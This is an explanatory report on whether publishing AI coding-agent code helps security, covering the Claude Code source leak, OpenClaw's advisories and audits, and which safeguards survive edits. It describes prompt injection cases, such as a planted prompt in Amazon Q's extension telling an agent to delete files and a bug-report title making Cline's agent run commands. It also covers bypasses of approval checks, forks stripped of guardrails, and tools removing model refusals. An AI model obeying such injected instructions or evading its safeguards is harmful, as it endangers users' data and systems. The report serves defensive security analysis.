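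Adversa says it found the flaw "in hours" once the source was public, and SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* also dates the discovery to after the leak. The leak very likely prompted the discovery but wasn't strictly necessary for it. In Adversa's test, Claude Code showed the user a prompt saying that the instruction contained too many commands to check individually. Anyone who had tried a long enough chain of commands would have seen the same message. Outsiders had also found a way around Claude Code's approval prompt before the leak, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) records.

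The source code showed why the flaw existed. In a comment, Anthropic's engineers indicated that they had set the limit on purpose, assuming that people don't write such long chains, and Adversa traced the decision to an internal complaint about the program freezing. Adversa also found a newer parser in the same codebase that applied the rules correctly but was switched off in public versions. A black-box test could have shown that the rules failed, but not that Anthropic had already written a better check. Finding that parser was the clearest benefit of inspection in this episode, because it bears on how responsible Anthropic is for the flaw as well as how to fix it.

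Adversa's broader conclusion is less convincing. Adversa argues that Anthropic skipped the checks because security analysis uses up tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. But it also describes the rule check as cheap text matching, which ordinary code can do without a model, and the complaint it cites was about a frozen screen.

It is surprisingly hard to say when Anthropic fixed the flaw.

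| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The source becomes public |
| 1 April | Anthropic releases version 2.1.90, which strengthens permission checks for PowerShell, a Windows shell |
| 2 April | Adversa publishes its report |
| 4 April | Adversa adds that version 2.1.90 "seemingly" fixed the flaw |
| 9 April | Version 2.1.98 fixes several permission flaws in Bash, the shell Adversa tested, including one that turned some refusals into prompts |
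| 17 April | Version 2.1.113 applies Bash refusals to commands hidden inside certain other commands |

Adversa ran its tests in Bash, but the release note it took to be the fix is about PowerShell. Anthropic may have fixed both at once and mentioned only PowerShell, in which case the Bash fix came out the day before Adversa's report. The Bash fixes of 9 and 17 April are closely related to the flaw Adversa described, but no entry up to 18 April clearly matches it. The changelog doesn't record how Anthropic found these problems. Anthropic had also been fixing permission flaws before the leak, so the later fixes aren't good evidence that outside readers made the product safer.

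### A copy without telemetry or guardrails

At 11:11 UTC on 31 March, less than seven hours after Shou's post, someone created a GitHub repository for a modified copy of Claude Code. Its author advertised that the copy had no telemetry, that its "security-prompt guardrails" were gone and that every experimental feature was on, according to the description recorded by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

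A modified copy of the leaked code confirms that people will strip safeguards from an agent as soon as they can edit its code, but the safeguards were mostly text. SourcePulse, a directory of code projects, reports that the copy's author removed instructions and refusal patterns that Anthropic had placed in front of the model, and that the copy now relies on the model's own safety training. Verdent, a software vendor, examined the changes and concluded that they were narrower than the description suggests and that the model's behaviour was "not meaningfully different". Both sources are fairly weak, but they agree on this point.

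The copy's author could not remove anything on the provider's side. Users of the copy still need an account or a key from a model provider, so Anthropic stopped receiving their telemetry but still received requests from anyone who kept using its models.

The official program also offered some of the advertised changes. The changelog mentions one setting that disables telemetry and another that skips permission prompts. An ordinary user therefore gained little from the copy except the experimental features, but an employee could also use it to bypass settings that an employer had locked.

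The repository's author had made no changes since 1 April when Ecosyste.ms last checked it, weeks later. Anyone still running the copy would have missed the Bash fixes of 9 and 17 April unless they added them by hand. Seger and colleagues had predicted this problem for modified copies of open models, and it appeared within days for this agent.

### What attackers did

Criminals began using news of the leak to spread malware almost at once, and they didn't need the code to do it. Trend Micro found that by 1 April they had set up GitHub repositories that claimed to offer the leaked source or a version with paid features unlocked. Some appeared near the top of Google's results. The download installed one program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and another that let the attackers route their traffic through the victim's computer.

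Trend Micro scanned for repositories that had appeared within a week of the leak and used related keywords. It found 104 and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. The same group had probably been running the campaign since February, using the names of more than 25 products. According to Trend Micro, the attackers relied on the hype around the leak and did not need the source code itself.

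An official release might have reduced this risk, because developers could have downloaded the source from Anthropic instead of searching for a leaked copy. But the same campaign also used the name of OpenClaw, which is open source, so an official repository is not enough to stop impostors.

Another attack, unrelated to the leak, happened the same day. For about three hours that morning, npm carried malicious versions of axios, a networking package that Claude Code depends on. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during that time may have received them. The attack ended before Shou's post, and both VentureBeat and InfoQ treat it as a coincidence.

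Supporters of withholding code worry most that someone will devise an attack by reading it. VentureBeat, SecurityWeek and Trend Micro all warn of this, but none names a case. Their reports date mostly from the first days after the leak, and a successful attacker would have little reason to explain how they found a flaw. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a later attack that began with a request to summarise a web page. The researcher, Johann Rehberger, has been finding similar weaknesses in AI agents for years, so there is no particular reason to think he needed the leaked source.

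### Questions from Congress

On 2 April, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to Dario Amodei at Anthropic. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports that he asked the company to explain the leaks and why it had weakened some of its internal safety rules. He called Claude "a critical part of our national security operations" and warned that the United States would lose an advantage if someone replicated it.

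Nobody could replicate Claude without the model, but competitors could copy the harness. Gottheimer's concern was therefore reasonable as a point about competition with China, but it had little to do with whether outsiders could check the agent's safeguards.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the letter publicly. Axios printed only the general statement the company had issued on the day of the leak. In a later press release, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office praised Anthropic for acting on his concerns, but the release refers to a different letter, about confidentiality terms that restricted sharing information on software flaws.

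Soon after the leak, InfoQ noted that Anthropic had given no details of any remedy beyond withdrawing the affected versions. On 17 April, Anthropic replaced the JavaScript program in its npm package with a native binary, compiled separately for each type of computer. It gave no reason, and speed or reliability could explain the change just as well as secrecy. But binaries are usually harder to read than minified JavaScript, so outsiders may now find the official client harder to inspect than before the leak.

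### Why a leak is an imperfect test

Unlike a planned release, the leak came without a licence, so a company that studied the code or maintained a safer version of it risked a copyright claim. This risk probably discouraged careful users more than criminals, so outsiders might do more useful work on code they had permission to use than they did on the leaked code.

Outsiders also couldn't contribute a fix. Adversa suggested three, one of which would have changed a single line, but it had to wait for Anthropic to act. In an open project, it could have submitted the change itself. Adversa's report doesn't mention any private warning to Anthropic before publication. Open projects usually ask for such a warning, although they can't enforce it.

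Anthropic had no time to prepare for the leak. Before a planned release, its engineers could have looked for flaws, reviewed the comments about past weaknesses and switched on the better parser. They could also have removed Undercover Mode, which customers never received. The leak may therefore make publishing an agent's code seem more dangerous, and more informative to outsiders, than a planned release would be.

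People who read the leaked source saw only one version of a program that changes often. Anthropic's changelog lists 18 further releases by 18 April, and those readers couldn't see what had changed in any of them. The leak also attracted far more attention than most open agents receive. A volunteer project that publishes 500,000 lines of code may wait a long time for anyone to read its permission checks, let alone find a flaw in them within two days.

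## Whether published code gets its flaws found and fixed

Outsiders quickly find flaws in a popular agent whose code is public, but users benefit only if somebody writes a fix and the users install it. In early 2026, researchers filed hundreds of valid reports against OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Its maintainers fixed some of the most serious flaws within days, but thousands of copies remained vulnerable to known attacks. Smaller projects tend to have fewer people reading their code and slower fixes. No good comparison between open and closed agents exists yet.

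### When openness makes no difference

Ross Anderson showed that, under idealised assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He first stated this result in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

It relies on a standard model of how testing makes software more reliable. Suppose a program has many flaws, some easy to find and some hard. An hour of random testing finds flaw *i* with a small probability pᵢ, and the developer fixes every flaw that turns up. After t hours, the probability that flaw *i* is still there is about e^(−pᵢt). The number of flaws that the next hour should find is therefore

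E = Σ pᵢ e^(−pᵢt)

The easy flaws disappear early and the hard ones linger. If the flaws vary widely in difficulty, the sum falls roughly in inverse proportion to the testing time:

E ≈ K / t

K is a constant that depends on the program. After ten times as much testing, the next flaw takes ten times as long to find.

For example, take K = 20 and suppose that defenders test an open program for 10,000 hours. An attacker who then starts looking will find 20 / 10,000 = 0.002 flaws per hour, or one every 500 hours. Now suppose the program is closed and everyone works five times slower without the source. The defenders get only as much done in 10,000 hours as they would in 2,000 with the source, so they leave more flaws behind. But the attacker is also five times slower, so the two effects cancel out and the attacker still needs 500 hours to find a flaw.

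| Situation | Defenders' testing, in hours with source | Attacker's hours per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 10,000 | 500 |
| Closed, everyone five times slower | 2,000 | 500 |
| Closed, only outsiders slower | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Open, outsiders add 40,000 hours of testing | 50,000 | 2,500 |

The first two rows tie, which is Anderson's result. The third row is closer to how a company like Anthropic works, because its own engineers have the source even when nobody else does. In that case, keeping the code closed helps the company unless publication would attract enough outside testing to offset the help it gives attackers. For example, if the source makes attackers five times faster, publication has to multiply total testing by five to break even.

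AI tools are probably making it easier to attack software without its source code, since models can now build attacks from compiled files. If having the source made attackers only 1.2 times faster, outsiders would need to add just 20 per cent to the developer's own testing to offset that advantage.

Anderson didn't think that real software meets his assumptions. In the abstract of the later paper he wrote that most systems deviate from the model in important ways, and that the theorem lets people concentrate on the differences that matter in a particular case. For agents, these are probably the most important:

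- **Who looks.** An hour of testing helps defenders only if the person who finds a flaw reports it. A famous project attracts many such people and an obscure one may attract none.
- **How fast fixes ship.** In the model, every flaw disappears as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, a reported flaw can sit for months.
- **Whether users update.** A fix does nothing for someone running last month's version.
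- **How fast the code changes.** The model assumes a finished program, but agent developers release new versions every few days, and new code brings new flaws.

### Comparisons of older software

Researchers have long compared open and closed software, but not open and closed agents. In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), Guido Schryen examined published flaws and patches for 17 widely used packages, including competing browsers, web servers and operating systems. He found no general advantage for open or closed software. Vendors' patching depended more on their own policies than on whether their code was open.

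In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones. They used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates security reports, and from the website SecurityFocus. Public disclosure of a flaw also sped up patching, raising the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

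Data from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has fewer confounders because the same team reports every flaw and normally gives each vendor 90 days to fix it. For flaws reported from 2019 to 2021, the average fix took 25 days for Linux, 44 for Google, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. These figures favour open code, but Linux's speed may also come from its thousands of contributors, many of them employed by large companies. Linux fixes also have to pass through the companies that ship Linux before most users get them.

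In Project Zero's browser figures, Chrome's developers took about 5 days on average to put a fix in the public repository, then about 25 more to get it to users. The same kind of gap between a public fix and its release left Firefox users exposed in Anthropic's experiment.

Many smaller open projects take longer to fix flaws. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites work by Frank Li and Vern Paxson, who looked at fixes for 3,094 flaws and found that 26.4 per cent were still unpatched 30 days after disclosure. All these figures predate AI tools that can find flaws in bulk, so they are a weak guide to how fast maintainers fix flaws in 2026.

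### OpenClaw's first months

OpenClaw is the best-documented case of outsiders searching an open-source agent for flaws. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's machine, can use the shell, files and browser, and takes instructions through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. It took its current name in late January 2026 and had more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks.

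*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories (notices that describe a flaw) dated between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came in 17 days, from a coordinated audit. Another 150 followed in the next 12 days, while the maintainers were still merging patches for the first group, and 247 more came over the next six and a half weeks. The pace went from about 4 a day to 12, then back down to 5. The reliability model predicts a falling rate, but the fall could also mean that researchers were losing interest.

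Many of the people looking for flaws in OpenClaw had a commercial interest in finding them. AISLE, a security company, used an autonomous AI system to find 15 of the first 73 flaws and advertised itself as the largest single source. Steinberger calls every catalogued flaw "a career trophy". This commercial attention is useful to users, but less famous agents are unlikely to attract much of it.

The maintainers fixed some serious flaws quickly. One let an attacker take over the agent if its user opened a malicious web page. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the patch to late January and the public disclosure to 3 February, and reports no confirmed widespread exploitation. Another flaw let a website guess the password of an OpenClaw program running on the visitor's computer. According to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*, the maintainers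 fixed it 24 hours after researchers at Oasis disclosed it. The security company Endor Labs found seven flaws in February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenClaw had patched six and that the status of the seventh was unclear.

OpenClaw's maintainers dismissed most of the security reports they received. In an undated account of its security work, the project counts 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746, or 57 per cent, as invalid. The share was higher among reports marked "critical", of which they closed 95 out of 109 as invalid. Steinberger's examples include reports that the agent runs commands, which it is designed to do.

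The OpenClaw project decides which reports count as flaws. It assumes that each agent serves one trusted person, so if a family or an office shares an agent and one member misuses another's access, the project treats that as expected behaviour. This design is defensible, but it leaves some risks to users out of the count of flaws.

A high number of fixes can also hide an unfixed underlying mistake. Suwansathit and colleagues traced 119 advisories to the code that receives messages. OpenClaw supported 15 messaging services, each with its own check on who could give orders, and these checks repeatedly identified senders by details the senders could change. Another 77 advisories concerned rules that match the text of shell commands. Attackers could evade these rules by splitting a command across lines or abbreviating an option, and patching one trick left others available. The researchers argue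 that OpenClaw needs unified policy boundaries because it makes trust decisions separately in each layer, and attackers can combine gaps between layers.

The record looks worst on updating. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet, more than 15,000 of them directly exploitable through known flaws. Some installations were exposed by their owners' settings rather than by bugs. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of open control panels, read the passwords stored behind them and took full control of the container an agent ran in. Readers of the source code can warn people about such settings, but they can't change them on someone else's server.

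### Add-ons that anyone could read

OpenClaw also has a marketplace for skills, called ClawHub. Skills can contain scripts as well as instructions. Attackers have used such marketplaces heavily. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one major community marketplace to steal passwords and keys. Another campaign, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

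Anyone could have read these skills before installing them, since a skill is mostly text. But the major marketplaces require no security review before publication, and most users evidently don't do their own. This seriously weakens the argument that publication leads to inspection. One careful reader of a harness can protect all its users, but a marketplace with hundreds of thousands of packages needs a reader for each.

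Malicious skills can also avoid the safeguards that readers of the harness have checked. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one that got its harmful program onto the machine through the model's instructions, bypassing OpenClaw's command rules. OpenClaw now scans skills automatically and lets authors appeal. In one month it closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

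All of this also applies to closed agents, which are exposed to the same malicious text. Li and colleagues note that several dozen products use the same skill format, including the closed editor Cursor. An open harness does make it easier to see how a skill gets its permissions.

### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, an American security company. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own recap, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. The project fixed all the issues that required action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

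The recurring problems were subtler than a missing password check. Sometimes a permission did not carry over correctly when an agent split a request into several steps. Sometimes the code checked one resource and then acted on another, or used several internal names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name missed the others. Long-running tasks also caused problems, because a user can withdraw an agent's access while it is working. Unless the harness checks permissions again before each action, the agent will keep using access it no longer has.

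These flaws had survived even though the maintainers had by then published more than 500 advisories and were using several automated scanners on new code. The audit combined OpenAI's Codex with review by human experts. Finding flaws of this kind likely takes someone who understands how the whole program fits together, and casual readers may keep finding the same easy flaws, however many people read the code.

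OpenClaw's code first appeared in November 2025, so the flaws had been public for at most about nine months before the August release. That limit reflects the program's age more than how quickly readers find them. Flaws in older projects can last much longer. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's own models found a 23-year-old flaw in the public code of the operating system OpenBSD. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* quotes a maintainer whose project the firm reviewed, who wrote that some long-lived bugs in it "had already been missed by multiple security audits".

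OpenClaw doesn't seem to have paid for the audit. It was part of Patch the Planet, in which Trail of Bits supplies engineers and OpenAI supplies models, subscriptions and credits. Neither company has published the payment terms between them. SecurityWeek reports that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and that the company gives the OpenClaw Foundation financial and technical support. OpenAI therefore had an interest in a good result, but the audit listed 24 flaws, which suggests it didn't hide problems. Because the code is public, another company could repeat the audit without permission from OpenAI, Trail of Bits or Steinberger.

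A developer that kept its code private could have hired the same auditors. Publishing the code mattered mainly because it qualified OpenClaw for help that the programme offers only to open-source projects, and because it let outsiders check the fixes.

Few open projects have as much support as OpenClaw, which lists OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and GitHub among its helpers and has full-time maintainers funded by Tencent. The wider programme is a better guide to ordinary projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed fixes across 19 projects in the first week. The programme now covers 72 codebases and 2,055 issues. Maintainers have merged fixes for 472 of these issues (23 per cent), but no one has yet written a patch for 67 per cent.

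Some flaws also go unfixed in the small programs that give agents extra tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) follows 53 flaws in these programs, which are called Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Fixes took 37.3 days on average, but developers left 12 flaws unfixed and never replied about three of them. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended.

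### What researchers did with the source

Published code also lets researchers build better tools for finding flaws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collected 446 OpenClaw advisories that identified a problem in the source code. They wrote search rules based on the earlier 229, then tested the rules on the 217 that appeared after the rules were finished. Testing the rules on the same flaws they were based on would have made them look better than they are.

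Standard scanners missed most of the later flaws. A commercial version of Semgrep, which looks for suspicious patterns in code, flagged 21.7 per cent of them, and the security rules that come with GitHub's CodeQL flagged 13.8 per cent. A clean result from a standard scanner is therefore little reassurance. The new rules raised the figures to 66.8 per cent for Semgrep and 75.1 per cent for CodeQL, but they also produced many false alarms on current code, so a person still had to sort through the results. Zhang and colleagues could not have done this work on a closed agent, because they needed both the code and a public record of its mistakes.

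Researchers have also used source access to describe how agents work. Barbaste and colleagues read roughly four million lines of code from eleven agents and catalogued 29 recurring design patterns. For eight of the agents, they also compared versions three months apart. Developers were moving rules about behaviour out of prompts and into configuration, which should make those rules easier to check. They were also copying one another's designs. For example, Codex adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks, which are points where users can attach their own commands. Such copying could spread a design mistake from one agent to the next, although the study didn't look for flaws or rank the agents by safety.

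Some research excludes agents whose code is closed. Barbaste and colleagues mention a similar study by Rombaut that covered thirteen open agents and left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct tests of safeguards. The researchers looked for ten kinds of safeguard or risky setting in 40 coding agents. Of the 400 combinations of agent and feature, they confirmed that the feature was present in 205 and missing in 83. As outsiders, they couldn't tell whether it was present in the other 112, and these unsettled cases were more common among closed agents.

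Zhu and colleagues classify 27 of the agents as open and 13 as closed, but their open group includes Claude Code, for which they used a copy of the leaked source. About half of the features they confirmed were off by default.

They then tested six agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, on 23 programming tasks with malicious material planted in the working environment, such as a misleading instruction in a project file. Each task could still be completed honestly. Automatic checks recorded separately whether the agent finished the task and whether the attack worked. To isolate the effect of the harness, they ran every agent with the same model, GLM-5.2, and compared each setting on and off over 2,500 trials.

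| Setting | Attack success when off | Attack success when on | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval of actions | 29.2% | 95.6% | More tasks completed |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 24.5 percentage points fewer |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 34.0 percentage points fewer |

(The starting rates differ because the trials for each setting did not all use the same tasks and agents.)

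Lists of forbidden commands also reduced attacks, and agents that used them completed slightly more of their legitimate tasks. But blocking one command often left another route to the same result. The large effect of automatic approval suggests that a user's settings can matter far more than one more undiscovered bug in the harness. The benchmark can't show whether open agents are safer, because the researchers could read the source of all six agents tested. Results with GLM-5.2 may also differ from results with the models people normally use in these products.

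### Flaws found without the source

Outsiders find serious flaws in closed agents too. In February 2026, a month before Claude Code's source leaked, the security company Check Point described several flaws in how it handled the settings files that come with a project. These files could define hooks that ran an attacker's commands when someone opened the project in Claude Code. Another setting could send the program's requests, along with the user's API key for model access, to an attacker's server. Anthropic fixed these flaws before Check Point published its findings.

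Check Point needed the installed program and a good understanding of its features, but not the original source code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) also lists four patched flaws in agent tools that it confirmed in the US government's vulnerability database, two of them in Claude Code.

Comparing these few flaws with OpenClaw's 470 advisories does not show that the closed agent is safer. OpenClaw has more places to attack because it accepts messages from many services and runs a server that other devices connect to. It also publishes an advisory for each flaw it accepts, including minor ones. When engineers at a company with closed code find a bug, the company can fix it without telling anyone, and outsiders cannot count the bugs fixed this way.

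### Harmful changes to open projects

Strangers can propose changes to an open project, which creates a risk that closed projects mostly avoid. In July 2025 an attacker added a prompt to Amazon's open-source extension for using its assistant, Amazon Q, in the VS Code editor. The prompt told an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker had exploited a badly configured build system to get an access token with too many permissions. The extension had nearly a million installations, and Amazon shipped the harmful change to users in version 1.84.0. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running.

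The harmful part was a few sentences of English, which ordinary code scanners aren't designed to flag. Anyone could see the change in the public repository, but Amazon still packaged and released it.

A similar attack on the open-source agent Cline followed in February 2026. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. Zhu and colleagues cite a demonstration on a copy of this system, in which text in a report's title made the agent run shell commands. Shortly after a researcher published the weakness, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It installed OpenClaw on users' machines and was downloaded about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. OpenClaw is not malware, but the attacker could have installed malware instead.

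Both attacks went through automated systems that strangers could trigger, and neither involved persuading a careful reviewer to accept bad code. A developer that publishes its code can avoid much of this risk by refusing outside contributions, or by keeping its publishing keys away from any system that processes those contributions. If it refuses contributions, though, outsiders who find a flaw can report it but not fix it.

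Developers who keep their code closed can also be attacked through the open-source packages their products depend on, such as axios. A patient attacker who becomes a trusted maintainer, as happened with XZ Utils, is harder to guard against. A popular agent with too few reviewers would be a tempting target. AISLE counted 3,400 proposed changes waiting for review at OpenClaw in February, when Steinberger still handled every release alone. A second employee of the foundation now shares that work, and each release needs a sign-off.

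### The data that would settle the question

The evidence so far comes from different agents with different designs, users and budgets. A better study would follow pairs of similar agents, one open and one closed, and record for each flaw:

- the date it entered the code
- the date someone first reported it, and whether that person had the source
- the date a fixed version came out
- how long it took for half of the users to install that version
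- whether anyone exploited it, and how severe an independent reviewer judged it to be

Anyone can work out the first date for an open agent from the project's history, but the developer of a closed agent would have to share it with researchers or an auditor. The study would also have to allow for popularity, since an agent with ten times as many people looking for flaws should have more reports even if its code is no worse.

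Researchers could reasonably compare Codex with Claude Code, but following a single agent whose code is opened or closed might be more informative, because its developer and users stay largely the same. Two such changes are the release of Grok Build's source and, in the opposite direction, Google's move from Gemini CLI to a closed successor. Reports of flaws will probably jump just after a source release as outsiders find those that have built up over the years, so researchers would need to follow the agent for at least several months before judging the effect.

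An experiment could measure the central quantity in Anderson's model much sooner. Researchers could plant a few dozen realistic flaws in a copy of an agent and randomly assign security teams to search for them with or without the source code. If both groups had the same time and AI tools, the ratio of their discovery rates would show how much the source helps. If teams with the source found flaws twice as fast, publishing the code would do more good than harm once outside defenders did as much testing as the developer, provided that they reported what they found and the fixes reached users.

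## Which safeguards survive when others can modify the code

Anyone who can edit a harness can remove any safeguard inside it. A safeguard survives if something outside the harness enforces it, such as a container that somebody else administers, a company's network or the provider's servers. The model's trained refusals survive too, unless the person can also edit the model. Publishing a harness therefore gives up much less control when its users depend on a closed model than when they can run an open one on their own hardware.

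| Safeguard | After an edit to the harness, with a closed model | After the same edit, with an open model on the user's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions | The editor can delete or reword them | No different |
| Approval prompts | The editor can delete them | No different |
| Sandbox that the harness starts | The editor can leave it off | No different |
| Container that somebody else administers | Still works | Still works |
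| Telemetry to the harness's developer | The editor can remove it | No different |
| Organisation's managed policy | The edited copy can ignore it | No different |
| Trained refusals | Still work | People can retrain the model to remove them |
| Misuse classifiers on the server | Still screen requests | None |
| Account bans | Still work, until the user switches provider | None |

### Safeguards inside the harness

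Prompt instructions are the easiest safeguard to remove, but removing them loses the least, since the model may ignore them anyway.

Users often turn off approval prompts without editing any code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code used full auto-approval about 20 per cent of the time, and that this rose to more than 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action by default. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic therefore thinks they had changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it.

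Other closed products have similar shortcuts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) mentions Cursor's Auto-Run and a "YOLO mode" in GitHub's Copilot CLI. It traces every public incident it collected to setups that allow all actions unless the user restricts them, and finds that people who start with strict settings often relax them and later forget they did. Publishing the code adds little to this problem, because a user tired of prompts will find it much easier to change a setting than to maintain a fork.

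The sandbox is harder for the agent to escape, since a command running inside it would need to exploit a flaw in the operating system. But the person who starts the harness can edit the code so that the sandbox never starts.

A sandbox can still restrict a modified agent if the whole harness runs inside it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes a design in which the agent runs unsupervised in a container or virtual machine. It works on a stand-in for the project's Git repository, where it can commit and merge changes without direct access to the real one. A separate program holds the passwords and keys and inserts them into the agent's network traffic, so the agent never has them. A fork with no approval prompts would face the same limits as the official version. This protects an employer whose staff use modified agents, but not if those staff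 also administer the container.

Removing telemetry probably weakens safety less than it seems to. Soldani writes that Claude Code's usage metrics cover speed, reliability and patterns of use, and never include code, prompts or file paths. Anthropic couldn't have used them to spot the command that deleted `exports`. The metrics are also off by default when the model runs on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

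### Policies that an employer sets

An employer can manage Claude Code's settings centrally, but Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device the employer doesn't manage, a user can bypass the settings without administrator rights, for example by setting a different address for the model, which stops Claude Code from downloading them. Settings files installed through device-management software are harder to bypass because the operating system can stop the user from changing them. But Soldani points out that these settings apply only to Claude Code, and a developer could call the same model from another tool.

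Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* states that users can't override Gemini CLI's admin controls locally. But the client enforces at least some of these controls, and its code is public, so an employee could presumably compile a copy without them. Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* acknowledges that users could get around a separate, company-wide settings file by pointing the program to a different file, and suggests a script that makes this harder.

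The same guide describes a restriction that would survive any edit to the harness, as long as employees' traffic has to pass through the company's web proxy. The company can have the proxy add a list of approved domains to every request sent to Google, and Google's login service then refuses personal accounts.

Companies can control access to Claude in a similar way. Soldani describes a gateway that a company runs between its staff and the model provider. The gateway holds the model credentials and controls which models each group can use. If the company disables an employee's account, the employee loses access within an hour by default. These controls would still apply to someone using an edited client. However, the gateway also sends permission rules for the client to apply, and an edited client could ignore those.

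### Weakened copies for oneself and for others

A user who removes the approval prompt from their own copy knows it is gone. An attacker who distributes a weakened copy is more dangerous because the victims think they still have the safeguards. The attacker could keep showing the prompt for some commands but let others run without it.

Server-side safeguards help little against such a copy because its requests come from the victim's account and may look like ordinary programming. If the provider noticed something and banned the account, the ban would lock out the victim but would not stop the attacker.

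An open licence makes it easier to pass off a malicious copy as the real agent, since the attacker starts with a complete, working one. But attackers don't need an open licence, and the criminals who exploited the Claude Code leak used the product's name to distribute ordinary malware. Users of both open and closed agents need a way to confirm that their copy came from the developer, such as a signed release.

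An attacker can also interfere without changing the harness. Some developers reach models through third-party routers, which pass requests to a provider and send back the responses. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a router can alter a response on the way. The provider might check a harmless response, which the router then replaces with a harmful command that looks plausible to a reviewer. A permission check could still block the command, but the model's refusals and the provider's classifiers could not, because the router adds the command after they have run. A closed agent has the same weakness if it lets users choose the model's address, as Claude Code does.

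### When the weights are open too

If someone runs an open model on their own computer with an edited harness, the developer's only remaining protection against misuse is the model's trained refusals, which people can also remove.

In May 2026, the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than 10 minutes and no specialist hardware, according to its report, republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In tests by the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card information.

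The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with his software and that these models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The newspaper doesn't report any independent check of these claims. Even if the download figure is right, it doesn't show how many people use the models, or for what.

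Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it doesn't release versions it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. Both statements focus on decisions developers make before release, while they still have control.

The published tests measured answers to questions, not what an agent did with tools. But many harnesses let the user choose the model, so connecting an altered one may take only a change of settings. The resulting agent would have only the safeguards against misuse that its user chose to keep. Keeping a harness's code closed does little to prevent this if the harness accepts other models.

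Some users of open-weight models still go through a provider. People who lack the hardware can rent access from a company that hosts the model, and that company can screen requests and ban accounts. But a banned user can move to another host or buy a more powerful computer.

Developers can also try to build in a safeguard that survives editing. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for its open GPT-OSS models so that they would contain less harmful knowledge. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that this could leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise when someone is using it for harm. Filtering the training data would also do little to protect the user in the disk-space case, because a useful coding agent has to know how to delete files.

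### What a provider sees without its own client

A provider can see much less of what an agent does when it runs in someone else's harness than when it runs in the provider's own. Anthropic compared the two using traffic from Claude Code, its own harness, and from its public API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude.

With its own client, Anthropic could link requests into sessions and follow an agent's work from start to finish, including how long it ran, when it stopped to ask a question and when the user interrupted. For other companies' agents it had no reliable way to group requests into sessions, so it studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time. It couldn't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades Claude ordered, were real or simulated. It could also miss a person who reviewed the agent's work later.

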